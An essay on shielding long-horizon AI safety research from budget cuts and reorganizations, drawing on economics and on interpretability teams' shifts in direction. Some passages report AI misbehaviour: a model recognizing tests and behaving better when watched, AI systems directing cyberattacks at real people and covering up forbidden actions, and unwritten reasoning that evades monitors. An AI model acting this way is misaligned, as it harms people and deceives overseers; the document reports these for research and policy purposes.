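# Protecting long-horizon AI safety research from budget cuts and reorganizations

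## Why long research programs get cut

Long-horizon AI safety research takes more than one budget cycle, usually two years or more, to produce useful results. A budget cycle is the period, normally a year, after which an organization reallocates its money and staff. Much of this research concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. In *Alignment*, the AI company Anthropic gives its own team the slightly broader aim of keeping future models "helpful, honest, and harmless".

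One alignment question that takes years to answer is whether people can fully understand how a neural network works. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, acquire their behavior through training rather than from hand-written rules. Interpretability researchers try to break a trained network into recognizable components and explain how those components produce its behavior. Another slow question is how training shapes a model's conduct in situations the training never covered. Developers can test current models now, but they can't test a theory about later, more capable models until those models exist.

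Research on both questions requires money and compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. An organization can ring-fence either resource, reserving it for one purpose and forbidding managers to move it to another.

### What a program can lose

A program can end if it loses its money, its people, its compute or access to models, or its mandate.

Losing funding does the most obvious damage, because salaries stop. Losing people can do as much damage even with the budget intact, because a few researchers hold most of a young program's knowledge, including which experiments failed and why. Compute is harder to replace than either. A team that studies a model's internal activity needs the model and chips to run it on, and extra salary money will not buy access to a model its owner keeps private. These losses tend to happen together. Salib (2024) recounts in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*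 that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, one of them saying the team had been "struggling for compute".

Outsiders are most likely to overlook the loss of a program's mandate, since the team and its name can survive it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had shifted substantially toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems they could tackle directly.

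Both teams describe the change as their own choice, and Lindsey's reasons are strong. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch less, and real incidents of misbehavior need investigation now. The change may well have been the right decision. Still, anyone who was counting on the team to work mainly on the original question has lost most of a program, which can happen without any change to the budget.

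### A budget round and a reorganization

Annual budget rounds differ between companies, but usually the finance chief forecasts revenue and, with the chief executive, sets a spending total that leaves the profit or cash reserve investors expect. Division heads submit requests that add up to more than the total. The head of research is given a budget and ranks teams for funding within it. Researchers also compete for compute with the teams training the next model and those serving paying customers. The board then approves the plan. If revenue falls short in the autumn, the finance chief asks for savings.

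Suppose the head of research has to cut 10 million dollars. The company has already signed its leases and cloud contracts, so those are hard to cut. A product team can show that losing money would delay a launch and the revenue from it. Cutting a long-horizon program delays no launch, draws no customer complaints, and leaves the next four quarters unchanged except for the savings. American accounting rules generally require companies to charge research against profit in the year they do it, so the savings appear quickly and in full. The harm appears years later, and people may never notice it.

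In interviews for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), 18 of 20 finance chiefs acknowledged a trade-off between delivering earnings now and making the best long-run decisions. Companies that had to stretch to meet their target were more inclined to delay long-run projects than companies comfortably on course for it. So how safe a program is from cuts depends partly on how the rest of the business is doing that quarter, which has nothing to do with the merits of the research.

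A reorganization, meaning a change in whom a team reports to, what it is for or whether it exists, can happen at any time. The chief executive or a new research head restructures the teams, and the program gets a manager who did not commission it and has their own targets. That manager can keep it, merge it into a neighboring team or redirect it to something more urgent. The incentives favor the last two. If the program succeeds, much of the credit goes to whoever started it, while its costs count against the new manager every year. Stopping it is also easiest early on, when the manager can still blame the predecessor. Several of the finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues that this is why big write-offs often come with a change of management.

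### Why companies underinvest in long research

Companies lack strong reasons to pay for this work, which makes budget rounds more harmful. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research often proves useful in fields far from the business of the company that paid for it, so the company collects only part of the return. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, generalized the argument. Research produces information, which is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge its value before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. Using the information also reveals at least part of it, and employees who change jobs carry it to competitors. Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy would underinvest in research, and most of all in basic research, because its output serves only as an input to other research.

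Alignment fits this argument fairly well. If one developer publishes a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, every competitor can use it, and much of the benefit comes from preventing accidents that would have harmed people who aren't any developer's customers. But a model that does what its users intend is a better product, so a developer captures some of the return on alignment work, mostly from work that improves the next release. I therefore expect long-horizon work to be neglected more than safety work as a whole.

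Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of the early argument but thought both papers had oversimplified uncertainty. In many real projects, events took a path that people had not imagined, let alone given a probability. So when a research head demands an expected return from a long-horizon team, nobody can honestly supply one.

Arrow did see one partial remedy within private business. A large corporation can act as its own insurer by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue. That protection lasts only as long as the revenue does. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010) reports that after AT&T's 1984 breakup, research with no payoff within several years became hard to justify at Bell Labs.

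### Short-termism and measured effort

Managers may cut long research even when their company would gain from it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers may sacrifice the future for this year's profit even when investors recognize what they are doing. This answers the usual objection that such a sacrifice would only lower the share price.

In the model, investors use current earnings to forecast later ones. A manager can raise current earnings by dropping investments that outsiders cannot see. Investors expect this and discount the figures accordingly, so nobody is fooled. But they apply the discount whatever this particular manager does, and a manager who invests properly ends up looking worse than the company really is. Stein likens the trap to a prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium, the manager accepts an investment only if each dollar put in brings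 back at least this much a year later:

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate, $\pi$ is the weight the manager puts on today's share price, and $\alpha_0$ is how strongly the latest earnings move investors' forecasts. If $\pi$ is zero, the required return is $1+r$, which is the efficient level. With made-up values of 10% for $r$, 0.05 for $\pi$ and 0.2 for $\alpha_0$, the required return rises to about 1.27. The manager then rejects all projects that return less than 27%, although the company would gain from any project that returns more than 10%.

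The model only partly applies to AI companies. Firms report research spending as a separate item, so investors can see some of it. But the total does not show how much went to long-horizon questions, so a company could cut that work without changing the reported figure. The pressure to raise current earnings is also weaker at start-ups, because their current earnings are a poor predictor of their future earnings. The pressure is stronger when a research unit is part of a mature business. Stein warned that the demand for current earnings there can divert the unit's funds.

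Executives say they behave much as the theory predicts. Graham and colleagues surveyed 401 of them and asked what their company might do if it seemed about to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. They found that 79.9% agreed it would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, rising to 90% at technology firms. Another option, delaying a new project even at a small sacrifice in value, drew agreement from 55.3%. Only 7.9% agreed that their company would alter accounting assumptions. Separately, 78% said they would give up economic value for smoother earnings.

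Another question described a project returning 16% at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. On average, executives put the probability of taking it at 80% if the company would still match analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project meant missing them by ten cents a share. The cases were hypothetical, roughly a tenth of the executives approached responded, and the spending question grouped research with advertising and maintenance. The survey is good evidence that managers treat research as adjustable, but weaker evidence of how much they cut. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* presents a model of the whole economy in which such choices reduce growth every year rather than canceling out across firms.

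A program can also decline without being cut. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill whatever the test covered. In the model, a reward for one task draws attention away from the others, so the harder the others are to measure, the weaker the reward should be. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well.

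Suppose a safety team has to support product launches and also work on a five-year research question. Launch support produces countable results, such as deadlines met and bugs found, while the research question may produce none for eighteen months. If promotions depend on countable results, researchers will drift toward launch support even if no manager decided against the long-term work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which is a reason to give long-horizon work its own staff.

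### The commitment problem

Suppose a manager understands all this and sincerely promises five years of funding. The program costs $10 million a year and should produce a result worth $80 million to the company at the end. After two years, revenue falls short. The company should continue, because finishing costs another $30 million and the result should still be worth $80 million. But the manager sees only an even chance of still being in the job when the result arrives, so he or she values it at $40 million and finishing at a net gain of $10 million. If avoiding a missed target this year is worth $15 million to the manager, the manager will cut the program.

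Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that was best for someone when they made it is no longer best for them when the time comes to carry it out. The manager in the example never lied, so sincerity is a poor guide to whether a promise will hold. That depends on the consequences of breaking it and on who has the power to break it. Researchers who expect the money to vanish in year three will choose two-year questions from the start, so an unprotected promise can fail to produce long-horizon research even if the manager keeps it.

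### What protection costs

Protecting a project gives up some of the valuable freedom to stop it. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and gradually dropping the less promising ones as information accumulates. He also warned that shifting risk away from people weakens their incentives, and that insurance against failed research would greatly reduce the drive to succeed. Charles Hitch, commenting on the paper, described this problem in military aircraft development, where companies won contracts with optimistic designs, had their costs reimbursed, and then faced no further competition. The economist Michael Jensen, whose view Stein was disputing, held that investor pressure disciplines managers who would otherwise spend money on their own preferences.

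Suppose a program costs 10 a year for five years and has a 20% chance of producing something worth 300. If it is funded to the end regardless, its expected gain is 10 (60 minus 50). If a review after year two could perfectly identify failures and they were then cut, the expected cost would fall to 26 and the expected gain would rise to 34, which is 24 more than with guaranteed funding.

But suppose the review is poor, and half of the eventual successes look like failures when reviewed. A manager who stops every program that looks bad then spends 23 on average for an expected return of 30, a gain of 7, which is less than under guaranteed funding. The case for protection therefore depends on how much anyone can learn about a program in its early years, which varies a good deal between research questions.

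## Deciding which research to protect

Protection is worthwhile only for some programs. A program is a good candidate if its results will arrive after the budget cycle ends, stopping and restarting it would be expensive, no business would otherwise pay for the work, and its question will still matter when the answer comes. A program that clearly fails any of these tests can usually go through the ordinary budget round.

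### Four tests

The easiest criterion to check is when a team expects results. A team that expects to deliver something usable this year can defend itself at the next budget round by pointing to it. But the date depends on what the team counts as a result. Researchers may publish every few months and still be years from anything a developer could use, and their papers will protect them only while managers accept papers as results.

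The cost of restarting research depends mostly on people. Suppose an organization can save $4 million by closing a team for a year, but rebuilding the team later would cost $10 million. Closing it saves money on average only if the chance of wanting it back is below 40%. If the team has published its code and data, and newcomers could resume its work within two months for $1 million, management may as well close it and reopen it when funding recovers.

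Finding out whether a business would pay takes more care. Companies can have a reason to pay for interpretability, even though it looks at first like work no customer would buy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of neural networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of one Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata.

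So it is no longer safe to assume that interpretability as a whole lacks a sponsor, though some questions within it may lack one. For example, a lender wants to know why a model rejected a loan application but has little reason to fund a study of whether models would deceive their developers.

It is hardest to judge whether a question will still matter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but worries about later ones. If he is right, the questions most worth protecting are about problems that get worse as models improve.

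The answer also has to remain useful when developers change how they build models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects models eventually to reason in strings of numbers instead of words, which would defeat monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The team calls this problem a high priority but thinks researchers can do only limited useful work on it now, because nobody knows which current designs resemble future ones. A small exploratory grant suits such a question better than five years of guaranteed funding.

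### If advanced AI arrives first

A program that passes all four tests can still face the serious objection that advanced AI may arrive before the program ends. A five-year program starting in December 2026 would end in December 2031. If AI systems outperform human researchers by 2028, developers may need the answer years before the program delivers it, or may be able to get it from AI in weeks.

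The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AIs alone do its research than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods gave arrival dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

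Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on a score that combines many tests. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

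Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to take early dates seriously, but 18 months of results can't show that a forecast of 2027 is right.

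The AI Futures Project's estimates have changed considerably. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By spring, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project changed its estimates little and felt somewhat more confident (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the most aggressive version of its model at the time gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration it inferred three months later.

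A funder who rearranged a portfolio after each of these updates would have done so several times in one year. It makes more sense to spread probability over several dates and ask what a slow project could contribute by each one.

### How much more a slow project must offer

In a made-up example, there is a 50% chance that developers need results within one year, a 30% chance that they need them within three, and a 20% chance that they can wait ten.

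| Deadline | Chance | 18-month project | Five-year project | Five-year project cut to two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | late | late | late |
| 3 years | 30% | in time | late | in time |
| 10 years | 20% | in time | in time | in time |
| Chance of arriving in time | | 50% | 20% | 50% |

If late results are worthless, the five-year project needs to be worth 2.5 times as much per dollar as the 18-month one. That standard is demanding, but an explanation of why a whole class of failures occurs could easily be worth more than 2.5 times as much as a fix for one of them. People asking for five years of funding should have to argue that their project meets the standard.

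The figure of 2.5 assumes that both projects spend their whole budgets whatever happens. If each instead has $10 million to spend evenly over its life, and the funder stops paying once the deadline has passed, the five-year project spends only $2 million when the deadline falls after one year, and $4.8 million on average. The 18-month project spends $8.3 million on average. The five-year project then has to be worth only about 1.4 times as much per dollar spent. A funder can therefore afford more long research if the terms release unspent money once a project's question no longer matters, and if someone is willing to acknowledge when that happens.

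### If AI tools speed up the research

The last column of the table assumes that AI tools cut the long project from five years to two. The project then arrives in time in 50% of cases and needs only to match the 18-month project's value per dollar. The whole gain comes from meeting the three-year deadline, because two years is still too slow for the one-year deadline and the project would have met the ten-year deadline anyway.

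The same tools would probably speed up the short project too. If they also make it 2.5 times as fast, it finishes in about seven months and meets every deadline, so the long project has to be worth twice as much to match it. The tools more than double the long project's chance of being useful, but it compares only slightly better with the short project than it did before.

Starting a project now can leave more leeway than waiting for AI tools that would speed it up. For example, a project might be due in three years and take five years without the tools or two years with them. If the team waits, it can finish on time only if the tools arrive within 12 months. If it starts now, it can still finish if they arrive after 20 months, because it will have done 20 of the 60 months of work and the remaining 40 will take 16 months at the higher speed. Those eight extra months are a reason to keep a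 team on the project even if its members expect AI to do most of the work later.

Finishing a five-year program in two years requires a speed-up of 2.5 times. METR estimated Anthropic's recent acceleration at 1.9 times and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Counting only 80% of the 0.9 increase gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. At that speed, a five-year program takes 2.9 years and barely meets a three-year deadline. At the low end of METR's interval, it takes about three and a half years and misses the deadline.

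Even this comparison may overstate how much tools can speed up alignment research. METR measured improvement on tests that mostly have clear goals and checkable answers, whereas a long-horizon team may spend years working out what to test. If two of the five years are spent waiting for newer models to study, no tool will cut the total to two years.

Direct evidence on safety research comes mainly from tasks with a clear measure of success. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that would find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty program. It was moderately confident that it would succeed by January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. This is encouraging, though the original date may have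 been cautious.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team shortened its research horizon largely because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 on. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. They hope each feature will match a recognizable concept. The team's autoencoders got better scores for reproducing the original activity faithfully, but the team could not say what a given score meant for understanding the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team's announcement, Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of 2024.

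The team learned more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It also had little success using them to make models forget particular knowledge. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

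A result from Anthropic also influenced the team. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team took the difference in internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activity as it ran. The rate of misbehavior then rose to about 8%. Smith and colleagues point out that the researchers understood very little about the model's internals, and that a single pair of prompts had worked better than years of work on autoencoders.

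Forecasts mattered too, but less. Smith and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years and put extra weight on the next two to five. They would want quick feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away, because they doubt that basic research without milestones gets far.

The team kept curiosity-driven research but set limits on it. Researchers may explore freely for a set period, ideally two weeks, then must find a practical task that confirms what they think they have learned. If they can't, they may extend the period once. The team also kept basic research on how models reason and whether they have anything like beliefs or goals. It still regards full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" that should be judged by what it achieves on tasks.

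Another project the team describes makes the two-week limit look risky. The project, supervised by Lindsey, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character, which led to practical tests. Smith and colleagues concede that the project might have failed if it had started with such tests. They attribute its success partly to good judgment and partly to early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

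### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team moved a year later, mainly because other safety work now needed its help. Lindsey cites incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know why the models had done this. Anthropic had also found that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which made the worry about unwritten reasoning more concrete.

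The team also had a promising alternative to full reverse-engineering. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) described a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes a snapshot of the activity, and a second copy reconstructs the snapshot from that description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognized a test without saying so.

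Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translation into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, though not yet to rely on them as the main safeguard. The team still does basic research on how models think and how training carries over to new situations. Work on methods has also continued, and in October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved technique in *Circuits Updates* for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing.

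### The replies from defenders of full understanding

A reader commenting on Smith and colleagues' post argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The reader gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could not have known what mechanics or evolution would change and would have been hampered by a ten-year limit. This is a fair reason not to demand a detailed plan, but both examples are exceptional successes, and a funder also needs to know how many equally open-ended programs produced nothing.

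The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the more practical problem that interpretability takes extra effort, yet under the new approach its results have to beat those of simpler methods that never look inside the model. Projects then survive if they score well, whether or not they explain anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom found much the same danger in rewarding the measurable part of a job. The essay also criticizes translation into text, because the network writing the descriptions can invent thoughts the model never had.

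The most substantial reply is a set of new results. Many researchers had given up on studying neurons, the individual units of a network, because most of them seemed to respond to many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these mixed responses. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the mixing was mostly an illusion created by poor tools and by flaws in early models. In one well-known image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

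Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

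Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous response, praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. Knowing what most neurons do is also not yet enough to predict how a whole model will behave.

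If the results hold up, though, much of the disappointing evidence from 2024 counted against sparse autoencoders, not against the goal of understanding networks. A funder who stopped all reverse-engineering research because of that evidence would have stopped too much. That is a good reason to keep at least one team on a question after most of the field has left.

### Telling evidence from pressure

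A team that shortens its research horizon may be responding to evidence or to pressure. It is responding to evidence if something it learned about the question, its methods or the deadline would have changed its plans even with five years of guaranteed money, and to pressure if that money would have kept it on the original question. Outsiders can't observe what the team would have done with guaranteed money, but they can look for signs of its reasons.

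One test is whether bad results came before the decision. They did at Google DeepMind, where an earlier post in Smith and colleagues' series of progress updates was titled *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. Nanda had also already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. A team that praised its program in the spring and abandoned it after an autumn budget round would deserve more suspicion.

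It also helps if the team has said what would change its mind. Smith and colleagues list the assumptions their approach depends on and say they would welcome a complex method from reverse-engineering if it verifiably worked. Goodfire's results give them a chance to act on that statement.

Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Much of the evidence is public, including the incidents and the tests of unwritten reasoning, and it strongly supports having someone do the urgent work. It does not settle whether that should be the people studying the long-term question. Anthropic could have hired a second team for the urgent work. It may have had good reasons not to, since few people have the skills, but an outsider judging the change should ask why it did not.

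The most useful documents would be head counts and compute allocations for each line of research before and after the change, along with a record of any change of manager in the preceding months. A company could also keep a public record of its research goals. Anthropic already does this for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose archive lists each former goal's original wording, the date Anthropic set it, its target date and what became of it. A similar record for long-horizon research would let outsiders compare a team's stated reasons for changing direction with its original goals.

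## Setting the funding term and the reviews

After choosing a program, a funder must decide how long to guarantee the program's funding and what can end the guarantee. Short grants with frequent reviews let the funder stop funding failures before spending much on them. But they also give researchers a reason to avoid work that will look bad at the next review, which includes most long-horizon work in its early stages.

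### Why a good contract forgives early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who chooses a method in each of two periods. Only the conventional method has a known success rate, and a first attempt at the new one is more likely to fail. But a success would show that the new method is better, and the worker could then keep using it. After a failure, the worker can go back to the conventional method.

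Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method either succeeds nine times in ten or never works, and a first attempt has a 40% chance of success. A worker who stays with the conventional method expects 1.0 successes over the two periods. A worker who tries the new one expects 0.4 in the first period and 0.66 in the second, or 1.06 in all. Exploring is worthwhile whenever

$$E[p_2] \;\ge\; p_1 - \frac{p_1\,(E[p_2|S]-p_1)}{1+(E[p_2|S]-p_1)}$$

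Here $p_1$ is the conventional method's chance of success, $E[p_2]$ is the new method's expected chance of success on the first attempt, and $E[p_2|S]$ is its expected chance after one success. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.36, so a first attempt is worth making even if its chance of success is well below one half.

The worker also has to want to explore. If the employer pays $100,000 for every success, the explorer expects $106,000 and the conventional worker $100,000. The extra $6,000 won't make up for much extra effort. If the employer instead pays nothing for a first-period success and about $160,600 for a second-period one, the explorer still expects $106,000, but the conventional worker expects only about $80,000. The employer spends the same amount on an explorer, but the worker now gains about $26,000 by exploring, roughly four times as much as before. Early success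 is more common among people who play safe, so paying for it weakens the incentive to explore.

The best contract in Manso's model can even reward early failure, so someone who does well at first and badly later may earn less than someone who fails twice. Manso also finds that a long-term commitment and timely feedback are essential for exploration but matter little for routine work. The threat of dismissal has mixed effects, because it discourages shirking but also pushes people toward the conventional method. The model therefore doesn't justify giving a research team complete protection from dismissal.

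### A laboratory test

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a decent recipe for selling in the business district. The most profitable location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so people who moved there usually lost money at first. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five contracts.

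| Contract | Participants | Found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds only | 47 | 80% |
| Last ten rounds only, but the game ends after round ten if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
| As above, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

The threat of early termination removed nearly all the benefit of forgiving early losses. Adding a modest payment for those who failed restored more than half of that lost benefit. The payment was well below the reward for success. Participants on the forgiving contract earned an average profit of 140 francs in the last round, and half the profit from ten such rounds would be 700 francs, nearly three times the payment.

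Ederer and Manso point out that the damage depended on where they set the threshold. People could reach the 800-franc threshold without exploring. Anyone designing a review can likewise ask whether a team could pass it with safe work alone. If so, the review will push the team toward safe work.

The sessions lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, conditions very different from those of a research career. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang et al., 2025) is a registered repeat of the experiment in China and the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

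### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best evidence from working scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compares life scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an endowed American institute, with similar scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research. HHMI appointed people for five years, let them change direction, and usually renewed them at least once. If it did not renew them, it phased out their money over two years. The NIH paid for specified projects and was much less forgiving at renewal. Its standard laboratory grant, the R01, now usually runs for four or five years, so the stated term is not the main difference between the two systems.

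HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the benefit of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from that scientist's earlier record, then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. They also compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment date, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent.

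After appointment, HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison group, and about 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, publishing about 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. Their research also moved toward newer topics.

The researchers took the extra failures as a sign that HHMI investigators were making riskier bets, and had not simply been rising stars when HHMI chose them. The failures are weaker evidence of this than they first seem, because if total output rose 39% and failures rose 35%, the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The share that became top papers rose by about 40%, and a panel that was good at spotting rising researchers could produce that pattern too. Matching on past publications can't capture what the panel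 learned from an applicant's unpublished results. HHMI also gave its investigators money and prestige, and prestige attracts citations.

The change of topics is harder to explain by selection alone. The study makes it likely that the whole package helps scientists with a strong record, but it can't separate the effect of the five-year term from the effects of the money, the freedom or the gentle exit.

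### What gaps in funding do to a laboratory

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied R01 grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. For more than a fifth of them, the new money came over 30 days late. The researchers followed the laboratories' staff by linking the grants to university payrolls and tax records.

In laboratories with a single R01, a late renewal made staff members 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to no longer be working in the United States. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of the people it pushed out of American jobs seem to have left the country, and most published less afterward. Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. The increase was largest among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, at 6.1 points. Faculty members, whose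 universities employ them on long contracts, kept their jobs.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months. Tham and colleagues infer that universities can't bridge even a short gap. Uncertainty probably matters as well, since staff in a laboratory whose grant has run out don't know whether it will be renewed. One laboratory head described a technician who took another job before the money arrived.

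Laboratories with more than one R01 showed no effect. This is a strong argument for holding two smaller grants that end in different years rather than one large grant, provided that the two funders don't withdraw at the same time.

### The American grant terminations

Until 2025, scientists could reasonably treat a multi-year NIH grant as safe. Early terminations were rare and typically followed misconduct or other serious violations, according to *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of researchers in NIH training programs. In early 2025 the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion. Oliveira et al. (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, found that early-career researchers lost a disproportionate share. Ginexi (2026), in *Ginexi Written Testimony*, reported that the NIH had terminated or suspended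 at least 5,468 grants by April 2026, and that over $450 million was still lost after courts had ordered grants restored.

The stated term gave these researchers no protection. Tony Ward, a public health professor in Montana, was about to start the second year of a five-year grant when the NIH ended it by email without notice, saying that the project no longer matched the agency's priorities. Ward laid off two employees (*Federal funding uncertainty leaves US research in limbo*, The Analytical Scientist).

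A good review did not protect GenderMag, a software engineering project. The National Science Foundation rescinded two grants for GenderMag a few weeks after approving the project's latest annual report, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026). A funder can also end an entire long-term program. John Quackenbush, a computational biologist at Harvard, had expected a second award of nearly $7 million over seven years, but the government ended the program that would have funded it. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Federal funding cuts driving Massachusetts brain drain* reports that his laboratory went from eight postdoctoral researchers to two.

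Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, notes that the NIH's total budget suggests little has changed for grantees and hides deeper disruption. Similarly, a company's promise to hold its total safety budget steady doesn't protect any particular team's funding.

Restoring the NIH grants repaired only part of the damage. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) reports that in a Stat survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees, 35% said all their funding had returned after the initial cuts and 27% said none had. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond. But even a researcher who was "ecstatic" at getting a grant back told The Chronicle of Higher Education that another termination was possible (*Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal*, 2025). Someone who believes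 that will plan shorter projects, even with a written promise of longer funding.

### How far the biomedical evidence carries over

Of the study's findings, those on funding gaps apply best to alignment teams, which also depend on a few people's knowledge and often on one source of money. Alignment researchers can probably find well-paid work at an AI company faster than a biologist can find another laboratory, so a gap may cause a team to lose its members sooner, although some of them would continue safety research elsewhere. Permanent employees of a large company are safer, more like the study's faculty members than its postdocs.

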